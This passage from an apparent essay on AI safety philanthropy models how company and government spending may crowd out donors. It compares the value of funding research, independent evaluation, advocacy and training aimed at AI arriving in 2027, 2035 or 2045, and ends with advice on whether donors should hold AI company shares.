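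Outside spending in 2027 could also jump. Dario Amodei and others have proposed slowing AI development and moving computing power into safety research. *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (Gan, 2026) models where that power might come from. Taking it from research on more capable models delays those models, while taking it from customers leaves the dates unchanged and most of the extra safety work comes early. In one of Gan's simulations, taking it from customers lowers the chance of catastrophe from 75 to 51 percent.

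A policy like that would crowd out donors even on the short timeline. If it raised outside spending in 2027 from $3 billion to $12 billion, the ratio for 2035 would rise from 0.42 to 0.70, because a dollar given in 2027 would also be worth less. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* says its figures would probably shift if companies coordinated on a slower pace. But Mowshowitz takes the company's share-offering documents to mean that it won't slow down alone, so the jump in spending probably requires an agreement or a law that covers its rivals.

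### Technical research that companies also do

One unit is what donors spend on this research in 2027, about half a billion dollars. Companies spend about 5 units that year, 12 in 2035 and 18 in 2045. Their spending grows a little more slowly than outside spending in general because companies react early and have less catching up to do. Donors' spending again rises from 1 unit to 3 and then 5. Substitutability is 0.3, lower than the 0.6 in an earlier example for interpretability, because much of the companies' computing goes to experiments on unreleased models or to safeguards for products. Effective spending is then 2.5 units in 2027, 6.6 in 2035 and 10.4 in 2045.

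Because findings accumulate, the estimate should use the stock of useful research rather than yearly spending. Suppose research loses half its relevance every five years, and effective spending in 2023 to 2026 was 10, 20, 30 and 60 percent of its 2027 level. The stock would then be 5.5 times as large at the end of 2035 as at the end of 2027, and 12 times as large at the end of 2045. With h at 0.7, the crowding ratio is 0.30 for 2035 and 0.17 for 2045.

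A donor who funds this kind of research is therefore more exposed to crowding than the field as a whole. Donors are less exposed if they fund a subject that companies ignore, like agent foundations.

### Independent evaluation

One unit is about $100 million. Government institutes and the first paid auditors spend perhaps 4 units in 2027, 16 in 2035 and 24 in 2045, as more countries fund institutes and pass audit laws like the one in Illinois. The estimate uses a substitutability of 0.2, which is between the guesses of 0.4 for Britain's institute and 0.15 for evaluation inside companies. Effective spending is then 1.8 units in 2027, 6.2 in 2035 and 9.8 in 2045. With h at 0.8, the ratios are 0.37 for 2035 and 0.26 for 2045.

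These gifts also complement outside money. With the exponent c at 0.3, as before, a fourfold increase in outside spending makes a donor's dollar 1.5 times as valuable. The ratio then becomes 0.56 for 2035 and, with a sixfold increase, 0.44 for 2045.

Whether c is really that high depends on what evaluators can see and publish. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) examined how much AI was speeding up the company's research. METR could share its main conclusions freely, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, saying it could help other developers go faster. A larger grant to METR would not have changed that. Anthropic now plans to embed evaluators from several organisations and give them access comparable to that of its internal risk teams. If they can publish what they find, c could be higher than 0.3.

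The Federation of American Scientists' *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse* (2026) says that safety claims about AI rest entirely on tests by the companies or by vendors they choose. This overlooks Britain's institute but is true of most of the market. The federation wants a new body to accredit evaluators and help fund them. If it succeeded, and substitutability reached 0.5 by 2035, the ratio for that year would fall from 0.56 to 0.36, and donors could leave much of the work to others.

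### Advocacy and training

A gift for advocacy now faces the same opponents whether AI arrives in 2027 or 2035. What differs is how much money a success redirects and whether the success survives until the critical period. Outside spending is three times as large in 2035, each effective dollar is worth 0.42 times as much, and the effect has eight more years to fade. For a law with a half-life of 20 years, the result is

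3 × 0.42 × 0.76 = 0.94

The ratio for 2045 is 0.62. For relationships with particular officials, using Cook and Corlouer's half-life of 2.8 years, the ratio is 0.17 for 2035 and about 0.01 for 2045. Like the earlier steering example, these figures probably overstate the value of advocacy on the longer timelines. But they also assume that a law could matter by the end of 2027, and few could, which biases the figures the other way.

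Training favors longer timelines even more strongly. Someone who starts a six-month course in January 2027 and needs three months to find a job will work for three months before the short timeline ends. If a tenth of new researchers leave each year, they will work an average of 5.5 years by the end of 2035, 22 times as long. Multiplying by the field-wide ratio of 0.42 gives 9. The exact number means little because the divisor, three months, is so small, but no plausible amount of crowding would bring it below 1.

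The simple spending model described earlier supports this. In the comments on *How do AI timelines affect the urgency of working on AI safety?*, its author adapted the model to labour instead of money. With AGI expected around 2050, a workforce at 1 percent of the required size and a 20 percent return on recruiting, the model assigns everyone to building up the field until 2050. The author wasn't sure the adaptation was right, and doing no research for decades would be a disaster if AI came early.

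### Break-even points

Given Forethought's estimates of the future's value, and other things equal, a donor trying to prevent takeover should favour 2027 over 2035 only if the crowding ratio is below 0.78 (1 ÷ 1.29) using Mia's figures, or 0.65 (1 ÷ 1.54) using Will's.

The field-wide ratio of 0.42 is below both, as are the ratios for research and independent evaluation. If crowding and the value of the future were all that mattered, donors should aim most gifts at 2027.

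Absorptive capacity changes this, because the number of good projects can grow along with the money. Let K be the number of good projects in 2035 relative to 2027. The ratio becomes

(effective spending in 2027 ÷ effective spending in 2035 × K) to the power h

If capacity grows by 12 percent a year, near the bottom of Forethought's range for past growth, K is about 2.5 and the field-wide ratio rises from 0.42 to 0.86, above both break-even points. The ratio would be 0.57 with a low K of 1.5 (5 percent annual growth) and 1.26 with a high K of 4 (19 percent annual growth).

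The answer therefore depends more on capacity than on any other input. For 2035 to be the better target, capacity has to grow by about 10 percent a year on Mia's figures and 7 percent on Will's. Growth in the number of researchers alone could probably meet either figure, but the easiest questions will be answered first, and the supply of people who can run a new organisation or choose grants may grow more slowly.

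The next table applies the middle estimate of capacity to each kind of gift. K is 4 for 2045, assuming 5 percent growth a year after 2035. The last two columns multiply by the value of the future, so a number above 1 favours the later date over 2027.

| Gift | Crowding ratio for 2035 | With capacity growth | 2035 against 2027 (Mia / Will) | 2045 against 2027 (Mia / Will) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whole field | 0.42 | 0.86 | 1.1 / 1.3 | 0.6 / 0.9 |
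| Research that companies also do | 0.30 | 0.57 | 0.7 / 0.9 | 0.3 / 0.4 |
| Independent evaluation | 0.56 | 1.17 | 1.5 / 1.8 | 0.9 / 1.3 |
| Campaign for a lasting law | 0.94 | 1.97 | 2.5 / 3.0 | 1.3 / 1.8 |
| Relationships with officials | 0.17 | 0.36 | 0.5 / 0.6 | 0.03 / 0.04 |
| Training new researchers | 9 | 19 | 25 / 29 | 19 / 28 |

Each row compares dates for one kind of gift. The rows show that the value of training depends far more on having time than the value of research does, but not that training is the better gift.

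For the field as a whole, 2035 ranks slightly ahead of 2027, which matches Forethought's advice to funders, but the margin is small compared with the uncertainty. The field-wide ratio for 2035 is 0.13 if every input is set to the value that most increases crowding, and 3.9 if every input is set to the value that most reduces it. Neither combination is likely, but a donor who disagrees with two or three of the middle values could easily reverse the ranking. The low rank of 2045 depends less on crowding than on Forethought's view that China would by then have a large influence on the future. For 2045 to beat 2027, the crowding ratio would have to be above 1.5 using Mia's figures, or just above 1 using Will's.

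Research is the main exception, because it favours 2027 even after allowing for more good projects in 2035. This result assumes that findings accumulate. If only yearly spending mattered, the ratio with capacity growth would be 0.96 instead of 0.57, and research would also favour 2035.

A grant aimed at 2027 also has to turn into work in time. Suppose a donor pays for one year of research on 1 January 2027. Each month of delay loses a twelfth of the work that the short timeline can use. With a ratio of 0.57, the advantage of aiming at 2027 disappears after a delay of three months on Mia's figures and six weeks on Will's. Coefficient Giving's target for deciding on some applications is three months, so the advantage could be gone before the grant is paid. Only grants to people who are already at work would clearly keep it.

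### What to fund now

These comparisons treat the dates as equally likely. A donor also has to weight them by probability, and with a year left, many donors will think 2035 much more likely than 2027. With a five-year half-life, a research grant made now keeps a third of its relevance after eight years, while money invested at 5 percent a year after inflation would have grown by 48 percent. On the table's figures for research, giving now beats saving until 2035 only if the donor thinks 2027 is at least 85 percent as likely as 2035 (Mia's figures) or about as likely (Will's).

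That condition is hard to meet, though less so for research that stays useful for years, or for a grant that keeps together a good team that a donor couldn't reassemble in 2035. But a donor who thinks 2035 is three times as likely as 2027 shouldn't rush money into ordinary technical research merely because the field will be crowded later.

The stronger candidates for money now are gifts that need years to pay off:

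- **Training and recruitment.** Forethought gives outreach to students as an example of work that is much less valuable if AI arrives in 2027. The same delay makes it worth starting early for anyone who expects 2035.
- **Laws and institutions.** A campaign for audit rules or for a larger testing budget gains from the size of later spending, provided the result can survive a change of government. Early support for junior politicians is similar, because they need time to reach more powerful offices.
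- **Independent evaluators.** Donors should keep the existing groups going until auditing money arrives and bargain for better access and the right to publish. Larger grants can wait for laws that give regulators a use for the results.
- **Subjects with no customers.** Agent foundations and support for whistleblowers have little to fear from outside money, so a donor can fund them whenever good people are available.

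Donors who give substantial weight to 2027 should also fund established research teams and detailed plans that use existing techniques. Forethought considers such plans most valuable if timelines are short. The plans cost little and don't require training anyone first.

Companies and governments can take over most tests for hacking ability, cyber defence, monitoring of companies' own agents, and interpretability that helps engineers debug products, because they have their own reasons to pay for these. A donor might still fund a neglected question within one of these areas, or a public version of work that a company keeps secret. Biosecurity is a harder case. The pandemic record suggests that governments will underfund it between crises, so one British budget isn't enough reason for donors who specialise in it to leave.

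### Whether to hold AI shares

Forethought says that investing in the leading AI companies is most valuable on short timelines, because longer timelines leave more time for a crash or for rivals to overtake those companies. The shares appeal to donors because, if AI advances fast, they should make donors richer just when the danger is greatest.

With a deadline at the end of 2027, waiting for AI shares to rise can reduce the work a donor funds in time. A donor could give $1 million to an established team in January 2027, or hold $1 million of AI shares that triple by July. If the donor sells in July and the grant takes three months to arrange, the team can use only a quarter of a year's funding before the deadline. That is $750,000 of the $3 million, less than the original gift. The shares would have to quadruple in six months to break even.

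The result reverses if the critical period continues well into 2028, or if the donor can immediately buy something useful, such as computing power. Controlled AI systems that can do research at about human level would be better still, but Forethought expects only limited time to use them on a short timeline. A donor who plans to use them should arrange access and agree on conditional grants beforehand, because AI companies may not sell spare capacity during an intelligence explosion.

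On a 2035 timeline, donors have time to spend the proceeds, but the risk of a fall in value is greater. According to Mowshowitz, Anthropic's core business plan is to have AI improve itself, and the company says it will lose to its rivals unless it does this. A slow timeline would disappoint investors who had paid for that plan. If slow progress turned into a slump, a dollar held outside AI would do the most good.

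Donors whose wealth is mostly in AI companies should therefore sell some of their shares as soon as they can, pay for the urgent grants above and put part of the remainder into assets that don't depend on AI. Keeping some AI shares is reasonable for donors who can spend money quickly in a crisis. Donors with little money in AI have a weaker reason to buy AI shares, because Anthropic's founders and staff will already supply a great deal of money if AI advances fast.
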